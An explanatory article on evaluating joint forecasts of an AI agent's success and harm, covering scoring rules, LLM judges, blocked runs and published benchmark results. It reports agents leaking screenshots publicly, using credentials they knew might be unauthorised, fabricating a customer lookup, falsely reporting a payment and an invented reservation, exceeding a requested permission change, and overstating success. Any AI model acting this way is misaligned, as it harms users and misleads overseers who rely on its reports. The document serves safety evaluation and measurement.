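# Scoring and checking joint forecasts of an AI agent's success and harm

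## What a joint forecast says that two separate forecasts do not

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's publishing system, that carries out a task through a series of actions. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Before a run starts, the person responsible for it usually wants to know how likely the agent is to complete the task and how likely it is to cause damage. These are different questions, because an agent can fail without causing damage. An agent that acts on outside systems can also modify data or trigger irreversible side effects, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats as harm beyond task failure.

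A forecaster (a person, a statistical model, another AI model or the agent itself) can give one probability that the agent succeeds and another that it causes harm. A joint forecast also gives the probability that both happen in the same run, which the two separate forecasts leave out.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a company asks an agent to write and publish a help article that shows customers how to change their billing address. The run succeeds if the article goes live and its instructions work. The run causes harm if the agent exposes internal data, for instance in a screenshot of real customer records. A run can succeed or fail, with or without harm, so there are four possible outcomes.

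| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | Harmful success (q11): a working article is live, and one of its screenshots shows customer records | Harmless success (q10): a working article is live and exposes nothing internal |
| **Failure** | Harmful failure (q01): no article appears, but the agent has left the screenshot in a public folder | Harmless failure (q00): the agent gives up and exposes nothing |

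A joint forecast consists of four probabilities, q11, q10, q01 and q00, which sum to one. The first digit is 1 if the run succeeds, and the second is 1 if harm occurs. A marginal forecast covers only one of these outcomes. The forecast probability of success is qS = q11 + q10, and that of harm is qH = q11 + q01. The conditional harm forecast, q11 / qS, is the probability of harm given that the run succeeds.

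*A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* (Martin, Pate and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example with four such probabilities. Patients with an irregular heartbeat may have a stroke, a major bleed, both or neither. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner needs all four probabilities, because the drug lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding.

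### Why the marginals do not fix the joint forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives the help-article task a 50% chance of success and a 2% chance of harm. These two forecasts are consistent with any probability of harmful success from 0%, if every harmful run fails, to 2%, if every harmful run succeeds. The probability of harm given success could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 4%.

For any pair of marginals, the probability of harmful success must satisfy

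max(0, qS + qH − 1) ≤ q11 ≤ min(qS, qH).

The upper limit holds because every harmful success is both a success and a harmful run. The lower limit holds because qS + qH counts harmful successes twice and leaves out harmless failures, so it equals 1 + q11 − q00. Since q00 cannot be negative, q11 must be at least qS + qH − 1. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived these inequalities explicitly in 1935, and *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025), a statistics paper on treatments with yes-or-no results, gives the same interval. Each end of the interval is possible under some pattern of dependence between success and harm, so the marginals alone cannot narrow it further.

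The lower limit on harmful successes is above zero only when the success and harm rates add up to more than 100%. Cyberhaven, a data security company, found that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). That figure is a marginal harm rate. If agents had completed 60% of such tasks, at least 47% of all runs would have been harmful successes. With harm at 2% and success at 50%, the lower limit is zero.

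A forecaster who has given the two marginals needs to add only q11 to complete the joint forecast. The other three probabilities follow from these numbers: q10 = qS − q11, q01 = qH − q11, and q00 = 1 − qS − qH + q11.

### Why harm may go with success or with failure

Harm accompanies success when a forbidden shortcut works. Agents that change a program's appearance often have to show reviewers before-and-after screenshots. People can attach images through the website of GitHub, a code-hosting service, but agents working from the command line had no equivalent feature for private projects. Some agents therefore put the images in a public project and linked to them. The reviewers saw the images, and the user probably noticed nothing. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes how the security firm Glow traced the leak, which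 Fadilpašić (2026) covered on 30 September in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*. In its recorded reasoning, one agent presented the public upload as the only way to follow its instructions and let reviewers see the images. Glow's count shows that harmful successes happen in ordinary work, but it does not give a rate, since nobody knows how many runs leaked nothing.

Harm can just as easily accompany failure. An agent told to remove duplicate records may issue a deletion command that is too broad, failing the task and destroying data. An agent may also cause harm by persisting at a task it cannot complete. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, yet the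 activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns. Where such persistence is the main cause of harm, harm should be concentrated in runs that would have failed anyway.

So the direction of the association is an empirical matter, and it may differ from one kind of task to the next.

### Two forecasters who agree on both marginals

We can measure the difference with a running example, a task on which harm occurs mostly when the agent succeeds. Forecaster A states the true rates, shown below. Forecaster B gets both marginals right but multiplies them, as if success and harm were independent, to produce a product forecast.

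| | True rate | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful success | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Harmless success | 48.2% | 48.2% | 49% |
| Harmful failure | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Harmless failure | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49% |
| *Success, in total* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *Harm, in total* | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| *Harm, given success* | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2% |
| *Harm, given failure* | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2% |

Over 10,000 runs, B expects 100 harmful successes, but 180 occur. Checking the success forecasts and the harm forecasts separately cannot reveal this error. Harm is nine times as common in successful runs as in failed ones. The correlation between success and harm is only about 0.11, but the maximum possible with these marginals is about 0.14.

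Whether B's error has practical consequences depends on what the four outcomes are worth. Write u11, u10, u01 and u00 for their values to the operator. The expected value of a run is then

(1 − qS − qH)·u00 + qS·u10 + qH·u01 + q11·(u11 − u10 − u01 + u00).

The joint forecast enters only through the last term. If harm does the same damage whether or not the run succeeds, the bracket is zero and the marginals are enough to decide whether to run the agent. Often the damage will differ, because people tend to investigate a failed run and may find the leaked screenshot within the hour, while a leak inside a successful run can stay public for months. Suppose a success adds 3 units, a harm in a failed run subtracts 10, and a harm in a successful run subtracts 100. The run then loses 0.32 units on average under A's forecast but gains 0.40 under B's, so B's client goes ahead.

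Once the operator knows that the task succeeded, they must also decide whether to check the result for harm. This decision depends on the forecast probability of harm given success, however the operator weighs harm against the effort of checking. An operator who reviews any success with a harm risk above 3% would review these successes under A's forecast but not under B's.

B's method is common in medicine, where researchers often build one risk model per disease and multiply the results. Martin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Prediction Models to Predict the Risk of Multiple Binary Outcomes*, point out that multiplying is valid only if the outcomes are independent given everything the models take into account. After comparing methods in simulations and on intensive-care data, they recommended calculating joint risks only with models that estimate the remaining correlation between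 outcomes. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* also warns that separate risk predictions may not combine easily into predictions for groups of outcomes.

A product forecast requires success and harm to be independent only "given everything the models take into account", not across all runs. Suppose half the runs are on tasks with 80% success and 3% harm, and the other half are on tasks with 20% success and 1% harm, with success and harm independent within each half. A forecaster who can tell the tasks apart and multiplies the marginals will give the correct joint probabilities for every run. Across all runs, success is 50% and harm is 2%, but harmful successes make up 1.3% of the total instead of 1%. An association in pooled results therefore does not by itself show that a product forecast is wrong. In the running example, the forecasters give every run the same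 forecast, so such an association does count against B's forecast.

### Proper scores and calibration

To judge a forecaster, an evaluator needs a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and an observed outcome into a number. Some plausible rules reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes a run has a 70% chance of success, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. If the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, honestly stating 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% has one of only 0.30. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, because the expected penalty is then 0.21 for stating 70% and still 0.30 for stating 100%.

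A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A rule that counts how often the forecast falls on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% does equally well by stating 51%. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this theory to agents that restate their chance of success at every step. They prove that a weighted sum of strictly proper scores, one for each step, is strictly proper for the whole sequence of forecasts.

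A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies among runs with the same or similar forecasts. For example, about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of success should succeed. Calibration is desirable but not sufficient. If an agent succeeds in 90% of 50 runs on easy tasks and 10% of 50 runs on hard tasks, a forecaster who states 50% for every run is calibrated. A forecaster who states 90% for the easy tasks and 10% for the hard ones is also calibrated, but only this second forecaster helps in deciding which tasks to hand over. The squared penalty distinguishes the two, averaging 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

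The first forecaster lacks what statisticians call resolution. Raghu and colleagues show that a check comparing average confidence with average success inside each bin of forecasts cannot distinguish the true probabilities from a forecast that replaces them with the bin's average. Forecaster A also lacks resolution, because A quotes the base rates of the four outcomes for every run and does not indicate which run will go wrong. But A has the right joint distribution, and B does not.

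### What is known about agents' forecasts of success

Research on agents' forecasts has concentrated on success, and the forecasts tested in early 2026 were poor. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success at several stages. Before the task it saw only the description and the code, which it could read but not run. During the task it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In another variant, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table gives the average estimate minus the true success rate, in percentage points.

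| Stage of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (true rate 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| A quarter of the way through | +32 | +65 | +31 |
| Halfway | +28 | +58 | +10 |
| Three quarters | +12 | +45 | −10 |
| After the task | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| After the task, looking for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

After the task, Gemini's average estimate was 77%, against a true success rate of 22%. Confidence fell during the task about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so the fall does not show growing realism. The estimates also ranked runs badly. This can be measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the estimates' AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the task and from 0.51 to 0.58 after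 it. The margins of error were wide, with only 100 tasks.

The three models' average squared penalties after the task were 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, in the order of the table. Forecasting each model's overall success rate for every run would have given penalties of about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Recalibration easily removes part of the penalty. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's stated probabilities into observed frequencies, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and success across bins of forecasts) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of correction does not change the ranking of the runs.

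Later work suggests that overconfidence varies considerably with the model and the task. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before they acted. The large model GLM-5.2 was 13 to 15 points too optimistic, and two small models were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. In preliminary studies, *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to guess their test scores after programming tasks, rather than their probability of success. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently guessed too high, while Opus 5 usually guessed too low. The most accurate self-reports come from *AutoformBench* (2026), where agents translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Of 2,969 final reports of "solved" or "unsolved", 2,959 agreed with the grader, and the other ten falsely claimed success. Mechanical checking probably makes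 it much easier for an agent to know whether it has succeeded, and a help article has no comparable check.

Training can also improve the forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state with each action its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The model made six attempts at each training task in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, each of which combined the attempt's eventual result with a score for the confidence stated at each step. The score started from the squared penalty and added a small bonus, either for confidence near 50% or for confidence far from the task's average. Two versions also weighted successes and failures differently. The rewards were therefore not strictly proper as a whole. Across the four versions, calibration error over all steps fell from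 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the task success rate barely changed. A control version that rewarded only the correct format left calibration error at 0.43.

Much of that gain came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. Average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a calibration error near zero and a squared penalty of about 0.054, and the trained agents' penalties ranged from 0.044 to 0.054. The first three steps of each attempt provide better evidence of foresight, because the AUROC there rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. However, this rise came from the agent learning to recognise which tasks it would fail. It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although the same training in a second environment,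 TextWorld, did bring some improvement at this early in the attempt.

Forecasts of harm exist too, but researchers have studied them separately and mostly as yes-or-no warnings. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that predict whether an upcoming action will be risky, and measured how often the warnings were right and how many of the risky cases they caught. The models often had high accuracy despite missing many risks, because most actions were safe. Similarly, in the running example, a forecaster who never predicts harm is right 98% of the time.

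The closest thing to a joint evaluation is *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots. It sorts every attempt into the same four outcomes and reports how often each occurred, but it does not test predictions of them. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published score for forecasts of all four outcomes of an agent's run, and a repeated search found none. The methods for scoring and checking joint forecasts therefore come mostly from medical risk prediction, weather forecasting and seismology, and nobody has shown how well they work on agents.

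## Labelling the four outcomes and handling missing ones

A score compares a forecast with what happened, so an evaluator must first decide what happened. In the help-article task, if the instructions work but a link is broken, one evaluator may call the run a success and another may not. The same forecast would then get different scores.

### What to settle before the first run

The evaluator needs one written test for success and another for harm, and the forecaster needs to see both. Yes-or-no questions work best. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint study in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea wrote 5 to 15 such questions for each task. Where they could, the institutes asked about facts, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), rather than whether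 it disclosed "sensitive information".

A test for harm also needs a severity threshold, and published tests set it differently, so the same forecast could be right under one test and wrong under another. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, describe an automated judge for agents that operate a computer. The judge counts an action as unsafe if it is damaging and goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Small and easily reversed damage counts, and so does a failed attempt, such as starting to forge a passport number and giving up because the typeface does not match. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, count only actions that visibly change the environment, so an attempt that changed nothing would count as harmless.

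The number of rules also matters. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents 375 business tasks, each with one or more policies to obey. The agents completed 18.2% of single-policy tasks without breaking the policy, but only 7.1% of tasks with five or more policies without breaking any. The share of tasks they completed, whether or not they broke a policy, hardly changed with the number of policies.

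Some harm is discovered late, so the test should also set a time window for counting it, such as seven days after the run ends. Every run should get the same window. Otherwise, older runs will look more harmful because people have had longer to find the damage.

Finally, the forecaster should record the forecast before the run starts, together with the model, the tools and any limits on the run. These details can change the outcome considerably. The two institutes ran the same models on the same scenarios, each in an environment it had built separately. On Singapore's scenarios, the study's Model B fully completed 58% of its runs in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's.

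A joint forecast concerns what will happen, so a run that leaked no data should be labelled harmless, whatever the reason. Baek and colleagues used a different rule in their safety test. When an agent never reached the step at which it could have leaked data, they marked the safety criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the statistics. That suits a safety test because it prevents an incompetent agent from looking careful. In Korea's environment, 10 of Model C's 60 runs on the Korean scenarios had no applicable safety criterion. The share of runs free of harm is 38% if those 10 are excluded and 48% if they are counted as harmless.

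### How often harmful successes occur

Several evaluations record both success and harm, but not always in a way that distinguishes all four outcomes. The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, and 15.0% while respecting every policy. Levy and colleagues counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, so the 9.3-point difference is not the rate of harmful success per run. The two figures also do not show how many failures were harmful.

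*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives rates per run for agents tested on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A run succeeded if the final database matched the correct one, and a script searched the logs for rule violations, such as changing a booking before checking the customer's identity. Harm here means a broken rule, whether or not it damaged anyone. Without a safety check on its actions, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 22.7% of airline runs and 21.2% of retail runs, and every successful run broke a rule. In one retail run, when the simulated customer was reluctant to give identifying details, the agent searched for "John Doe" with an invented postcode. The system accepted this, and the run succeeded.

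The Singapore-Korea study reports how many runs met every correctness criterion, how many met every safety criterion, and how many did both. If meeting every correctness criterion counts as success and missing any safety criterion counts as harm, subtraction gives the counts for all four outcomes. Li and colleagues report all four directly. The table shows a selection of the results, and its Singapore-Korea rows come from Singapore's environment.

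| Tasks and agent | Harmful success | Harmless success | Harmful failure | Harmless failure | Harm, given success | Harm, given failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, Model A | 21.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 35.0% | 57% | 43% |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model B | 0% | 58.3% | 0% | 41.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Korea's scenarios, Model A | 50.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% | 25.0% | 70% | 13% |
| Korea's scenarios, Model B | 38.2% | 36.4% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 51% | 7% |
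| BeSafe-Bench, web, GPT-5 | 14.9% | 9.6% | 60.0% | 15.4% | 61% | 80% |
| BeSafe-Bench, phone, GPT-5 | 6.7% | 17.3% | 25.3% | 50.7% | 28% | 33% |
| BeSafe-Bench, phone, AutoGLM | 1.3% | 1.3% | 56.6% | 40.8% | 50% | 58% |
| BeSafe-Bench, household robot, GPT-5 | 41.0% | 24.8% | 28.6% | 5.6% | 62% | 84% |

Harmful success is common in some test suites and rare or absent in others, even for the same model. Model B had none in 120 runs on Singapore's scenarios across the two environments, but 42 in 115 runs on Korea's. AutoGLM's 1.3% rate appears to be one run out of 76.

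The rates are high partly because of how the researchers built the tests. Li and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite ordinary tasks so that they carried a risk, and the Korean scenarios place passwords and customer records where the agent will encounter them. None of these suites measures how often harmful successes occur in everyday work, where the rate may be much lower. A forecaster should not expect base rates learned from one suite to hold elsewhere.

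The last two columns help show whether harm accompanies success or failure. Harm mostly accompanied success in Korea's scenarios, but was more common in failures in the BeSafe-Bench rows. Pooling different tasks, as described earlier, may explain some of this. In one Singapore scenario, a pushy customer asks for suppliers' names and prices. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run of this scenario, but failed at least one safety criterion each time.

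### What the judge needs to see

Checking thousands of runs by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. The judge's labels depend on the evidence it is given, and an agent's own account is unreliable evidence. In a flight-booking run that Baek and colleagues describe, the agent reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through. No such message had appeared, yet the agent added "confirmed" flights to a real calendar. A judge that relied on the agent's account would have recorded a success.

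Screenshots can also leave out what changed. Chen and colleagues describe a task in which the user asked an agent to make all files in a folder, and in "any related parent directories", readable by everyone. The agent applied the change to the user's whole home directory. The screenshots did not show which files this affected, but SCOUT searched the machine afterwards and found that everyone could now read hidden files holding saved passwords and keys. It labelled the run completed and unsafe, which is a harmful success. A judge relying on screenshots could easily have recorded the run as harmless.

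Checking only the final state has the opposite weakness, because an agent can cause harm during the task that leaves no trace at the end. In BeSafe-Bench's household tasks, some safety conditions apply during the task and others at its end. One model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, met 74% of the conditions at the end but only 9% of those during the task. A judge therefore needs both the record of actions and access to the final state.

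Chen and colleagues compared SCOUT with other judges on a benchmark called AutoElicit-Bench. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of runs deserving a flag that the judge flagged). A perfect judge scores 100. All the judges below used the model GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Judge | Evidence it used | F1 for completion | F1 for harm |
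|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 43.5 | 11.1 |
| ZeroGUI | All screenshots | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| VAGEN | Tools to inspect the machine | 68.7 | 29.4 |
| SCOUT | A checklist of risks, written first, then tools | 74.5 | 75.4 |

Tools alone helped VAGEN to judge completion but not harm, probably because it had no specific signs of harm to check for. SCOUT first lists the agent's suspicious actions and then investigates them. The comparison is inexact because judges that inspect the machine had to evaluate fresh runs. The reference harm labels came from the benchmark's summariser and evaluator, so an F1 of 75.4 measures agreement with that evaluator, which may be wrong.

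The judge in the Singapore-Korea study did better, perhaps because people had written specific criteria for it. Human reviewers agreed with it on 95.6% of criteria in Korea's runs and 99.3% (405 of 408) in Singapore's. But small error rates add up over a run with many criteria, and Singapore's reviewers agreed with the judge on every criterion in only 91.7% of runs. When the true rate of harmful success is below 2%, a few wrong labels per hundred runs can outnumber the real cases.

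### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful successes and wrongly flags 2% of all other runs. In the running example, harmful successes make up 1.8% of runs, so the judge records a rate of

0.90 × 1.8% + 0.02 × 98.2% = 3.6%.

Over 10,000 runs, it flags about 358, of which 162 are real and 196 are false. The measured rate is therefore about 3.6%, twice the true rate of 1.8%. Forecaster A, who correctly forecast 1.8%, appears to have forecast half the true rate. Forecaster B's forecast of 1% appears too low by a factor of 3.6 instead of 1.8.

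If the evaluator knows both error rates, the true rate can be recovered:

true rate = (recorded rate − 0.02) / 0.88.

The subtraction removes the flags that would appear even if there were no harmful successes. The divisor is 0.90 − 0.02, the amount by which the recorded rate rises when the true rate goes from zero to one. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

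When harm is rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. With a recorded rate of 3.6%, a false-flag rate of 1% would imply a true rate of 2.9%, and a false-flag rate of 3% would imply 0.7%. Suppose the evaluator hand-checks 500 runs that were not harmful successes and finds that the judge flagged 10 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate then runs from about 1% to 3.7%, and at the upper end the corrected rate is below zero.

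The judge's error rates may also differ between sets of runs. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless successes and no failures, its overall false-flag rate rises with the success rate. To apply the correction separately to runs with low and high forecasts, the evaluator therefore needs error rates for each group. The formula corrects only the rate of harmful successes. To correct all four rates, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge gives each label to each true outcome, because a judge that is wrong about success can label a harmful success as a harmful failure.

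Published accuracy figures rarely include these error rates. They can't be calculated from an F1 score alone, and F1 also changes with how common harm is. The hypothetical judge above would have an F1 of about 60 if 1.8% of runs were harmful successes and about 92 if 30% were. We can still roughly estimate SCOUT's error rates. Chen and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 30.2% for the same agent on this benchmark. At that rate, if SCOUT's precision and recall were both 75.4%, it would wrongly flag about 11% of harmless runs. On tasks with a true harm rate of 2%, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 12% of runs as harmful.

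Having a person check every flagged run is usually better. In the example, the person reads 358 of the 10,000 runs and removes 196 false flags, which leaves 162 real cases. Dividing 162 by the 90% catch rate gives the correct total of 180. The catch rate remains uncertain, because the 18 missed cases are among more than 9,600 unflagged runs. The evaluator can estimate it by planting known harmful successes among the runs, provided they resemble the real ones. Checking flags also corrects many individual labels, which the formula cannot do.

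### Runs that stop early

Some runs have no outcome because they reach a limit on steps, time or cost, and evaluators often count them as failures. This is right if the operator will impose the same limit in real use, because the event to forecast is then success within that limit, such as "succeeds within 30 steps". The written test for success should then include the limit. If the limit is stricter in testing than in use, some runs counted as failures might have succeeded in use. Sah and colleagues found that the small model GLM-4-9B, working without a safety check, had succeeded in 14.7% of airline runs after 10 turns of conversation and 28.7% after 30.

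Raghu and colleagues show which probability the usual practice rewards. Written out, their weighted sum of step-by-step scores, the trajectory score, is

w₁·S(F₁, Y) + w₂·S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T·S(F_T, Y).

Here F₁ to F_T are the forecasts at steps 1 to T, Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and S is a strictly proper score such as the squared penalty. The evaluator fixes the positive weights in advance. By default they decline steadily, as in 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a four-step run. A single forecast made before the run is the case T = 1.

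Scoring each step separately is essential because averaging the forecasts before scoring them can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at the first step and moves to either 70% or 30% at the second. An honest forecaster's two forecasts average 60% or 40%. A forecaster who exaggerates the second forecast to 90% or 10% averages 70% or 30%, the correct final probabilities, and gets a better score.

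When the evaluator counts unfinished runs as failures, the best forecast is the probability that a run succeeds within the test's limit. This is lower than the probability that the run would eventually succeed, unless no unfinished run would have gone on to succeed. Suppose 60% of runs would succeed if allowed to continue, but a third of these need more steps than the test allows. The evaluator will record 40% of all runs as successes, so forecasting 60% has an expected squared penalty of 0.28, while forecasting 40% has one of 0.24.

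Leaving out unfinished runs and counting them as failures can both distort the score. Of 500 attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 finished and 145 reached the step limit. The finished runs took about 10 steps on average and the others 30, so dropping the others probably removes the harder tasks. Raghu and colleagues found that recalibrated forecasts had an average log penalty of 0.816 on finished runs alone and 0.657 when unfinished runs were added as failures. The same forecasts scored better the second way because they were mostly low, and low forecasts do well on runs that the evaluator assumes have failed.

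The exact remedy for an unfinished run is to average its scores for success and failure, weighted by the probability of each. If r is the chance that the run would have succeeded from where it stopped, its score is r times the success score plus (1 − r) times the failure score. The evaluator can estimate r by restarting the run from that point many times and letting it finish. This works if the reason for stopping gives no further information about the result, as with a fixed step limit.

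Raghu and colleagues prove this for success alone. The natural extension to a joint forecast uses four probabilities, one for each outcome the run might have reached. When a run stops early, its harm label may already be known. If the agent had already leaked a customer's record, the run was harmful however it would have ended, and only success is uncertain. If it had leaked nothing, both labels are uncertain.

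The remaining 192 WebShop attempts stopped because the agent's own output was malformed. Raghu and colleagues excluded them because such errors are probably related to the chance of success. For a forecast made before the run, it makes more sense to count them as failures, because the agent caused the stop and would also cause such stops in real use. Baek and colleagues also excluded runs that exceeded the step limit. In Singapore's environment, this removed 8 of Model C's 60 runs on the Korean scenarios and gave a success rate of 65%. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered the rate to 57%.

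### Runs that the forecast blocked

Outcomes are hardest to recover for runs that were blocked because of their forecast. Suppose an operator plans 10,000 runs and blocks any with a forecast chance of harmful success above 5%. This blocks 1,000 runs, of which 8.1% would have been harmful successes. The rate among the other 9,000 is 1.1%, so the rate across all planned runs is 1.8%. An evaluator who looks only at the released runs gets 1.1%. If the evaluator instead includes the blocked runs and labels them harmless because nothing happened, the evaluator gets 1.0% and penalises the forecaster for 81 harmful successes that the forecast prevented.

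Raghu and colleagues warn that their method does not cover runs that a monitor stops because they seem likely to fail. An evaluator can deal with blocked runs in three ways, which differ in the resources they need and in what the evaluator can claim afterwards.

The operator can finish the blocked runs in a sandbox, a copy of the real system in which actions have no outside effect. This gives every run an outcome and exposes nobody to harm, so it is the best choice when the possible damage is severe. But agents may behave differently in a sandbox. In the Singapore-Korea study, an agent that could not open a booking site decided it was in a test environment and invented a reservation. Some harms also depend on outsiders, such as a customer who finds a leaked record, and a sandbox cannot reproduce them. The operator can check whether the labels agree by also running some of the released tasks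 in the sandbox.

Alternatively, the operator can release a random share of the blocked runs and weight them to represent all of them. If one blocked run in ten goes ahead, each counts ten times. In the example, 100 runs go ahead and about 8 are harmful successes, which represent the 81 missing ones. Every blocked run must have a known chance of release above zero, and staff must not choose which ones to let through. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of about 27 on a count of 81. This method also allows about 8 harmful successes that the operator could have prevented, so it is acceptable only when the harm is minor or reversible.

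The simplest option is to limit the claim to released runs. The evaluator can then check whether forecasts below 5% were accurate, but not whether the blocked runs were dangerous. If blocked runs go unscored, a forecaster can also avoid bad scores by overstating the risk of any run that looks hard to predict, so the scoring is no longer proper, even if it uses a proper scoring rule. An operator who chooses this option should therefore at least report how many runs were blocked.

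Blocking only a single action still leaves the run with an outcome, because the agent can try something else. Sah and colleagues added a verifier that checked each action against the rules and sent rejected ones back for revision. On airline tasks, GLM-4-9B's rate of harmful success fell from 28.0% to 20.7%, and its rate of harmless success rose from 0.7% to 4.7%. An agent with a verifier is in effect a different agent, so forecasters should state whether their forecast is for the agent with or without it.

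## Scoring the four probabilities with the Brier and log scores

Once a run has a label, an evaluator can score the joint forecast against the outcome. The two most common choices are the Brier score and the log score. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, uses the Brier score, while the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Both scores work for any number of outcomes, so they can be used unchanged for an agent's four possible outcomes.

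### The two formulas

Write y11, y10, y01 and y00 for what happened, with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other three. The scores are then

Brier score = (q11 − y11)² + (q10 − y10)² + (q01 − y01)² + (q00 − y00)²

log score = −ln(forecast probability of the outcome that occurred).

Suppose a forecaster states q = (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2), in the usual order, and the run is a harmless success. The Brier score is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.22, and the log score is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. If the run had been a harmful success, the scores would have been 1.22 and 2.30. The log score has no upper limit, but the Brier score can't exceed 2, which is the score for being certain of the wrong outcome.

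The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", and defined it for any number of classes. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. Forecasting the observed frequency of rain, 30%, each time would have scored 0.42.

For a yes-or-no event, this formula gives twice the squared penalty used in earlier sections, because it counts the gap for "no" as well as the gap for "yes". Published Brier scores may follow either convention, so comparing them requires knowing which one each uses.

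### Why the true probabilities score best

Take a single outcome with true probability p and forecast probability q. Its expected squared gap is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), so the expected Brier score over all four outcomes is a fixed amount plus the sum of the four squared errors, (q − p)². That sum is zero if the forecaster states the true probabilities and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

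For the log score, the expected score is the sum of −p·ln q over the four outcomes. The excess over an honest forecast is

D = sum of p·ln(p/q),

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth. To see that D is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p gives

−D = sum of p·ln(q/p) ≤ sum of (q − p) ≤ 0,

where the sums cover the outcomes with p above zero. Equality requires q = p for every outcome, so the log score is strictly proper too.

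The Brier and log scores are two of many strictly proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that any bounded, strictly convex function of the probabilities generates one. The choice of score matters because strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper scores can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better.

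### The link between success and harm

Either score can be split into parts that show how much of it comes from success, from harm and from the link between them. The parts differ between the two scores.

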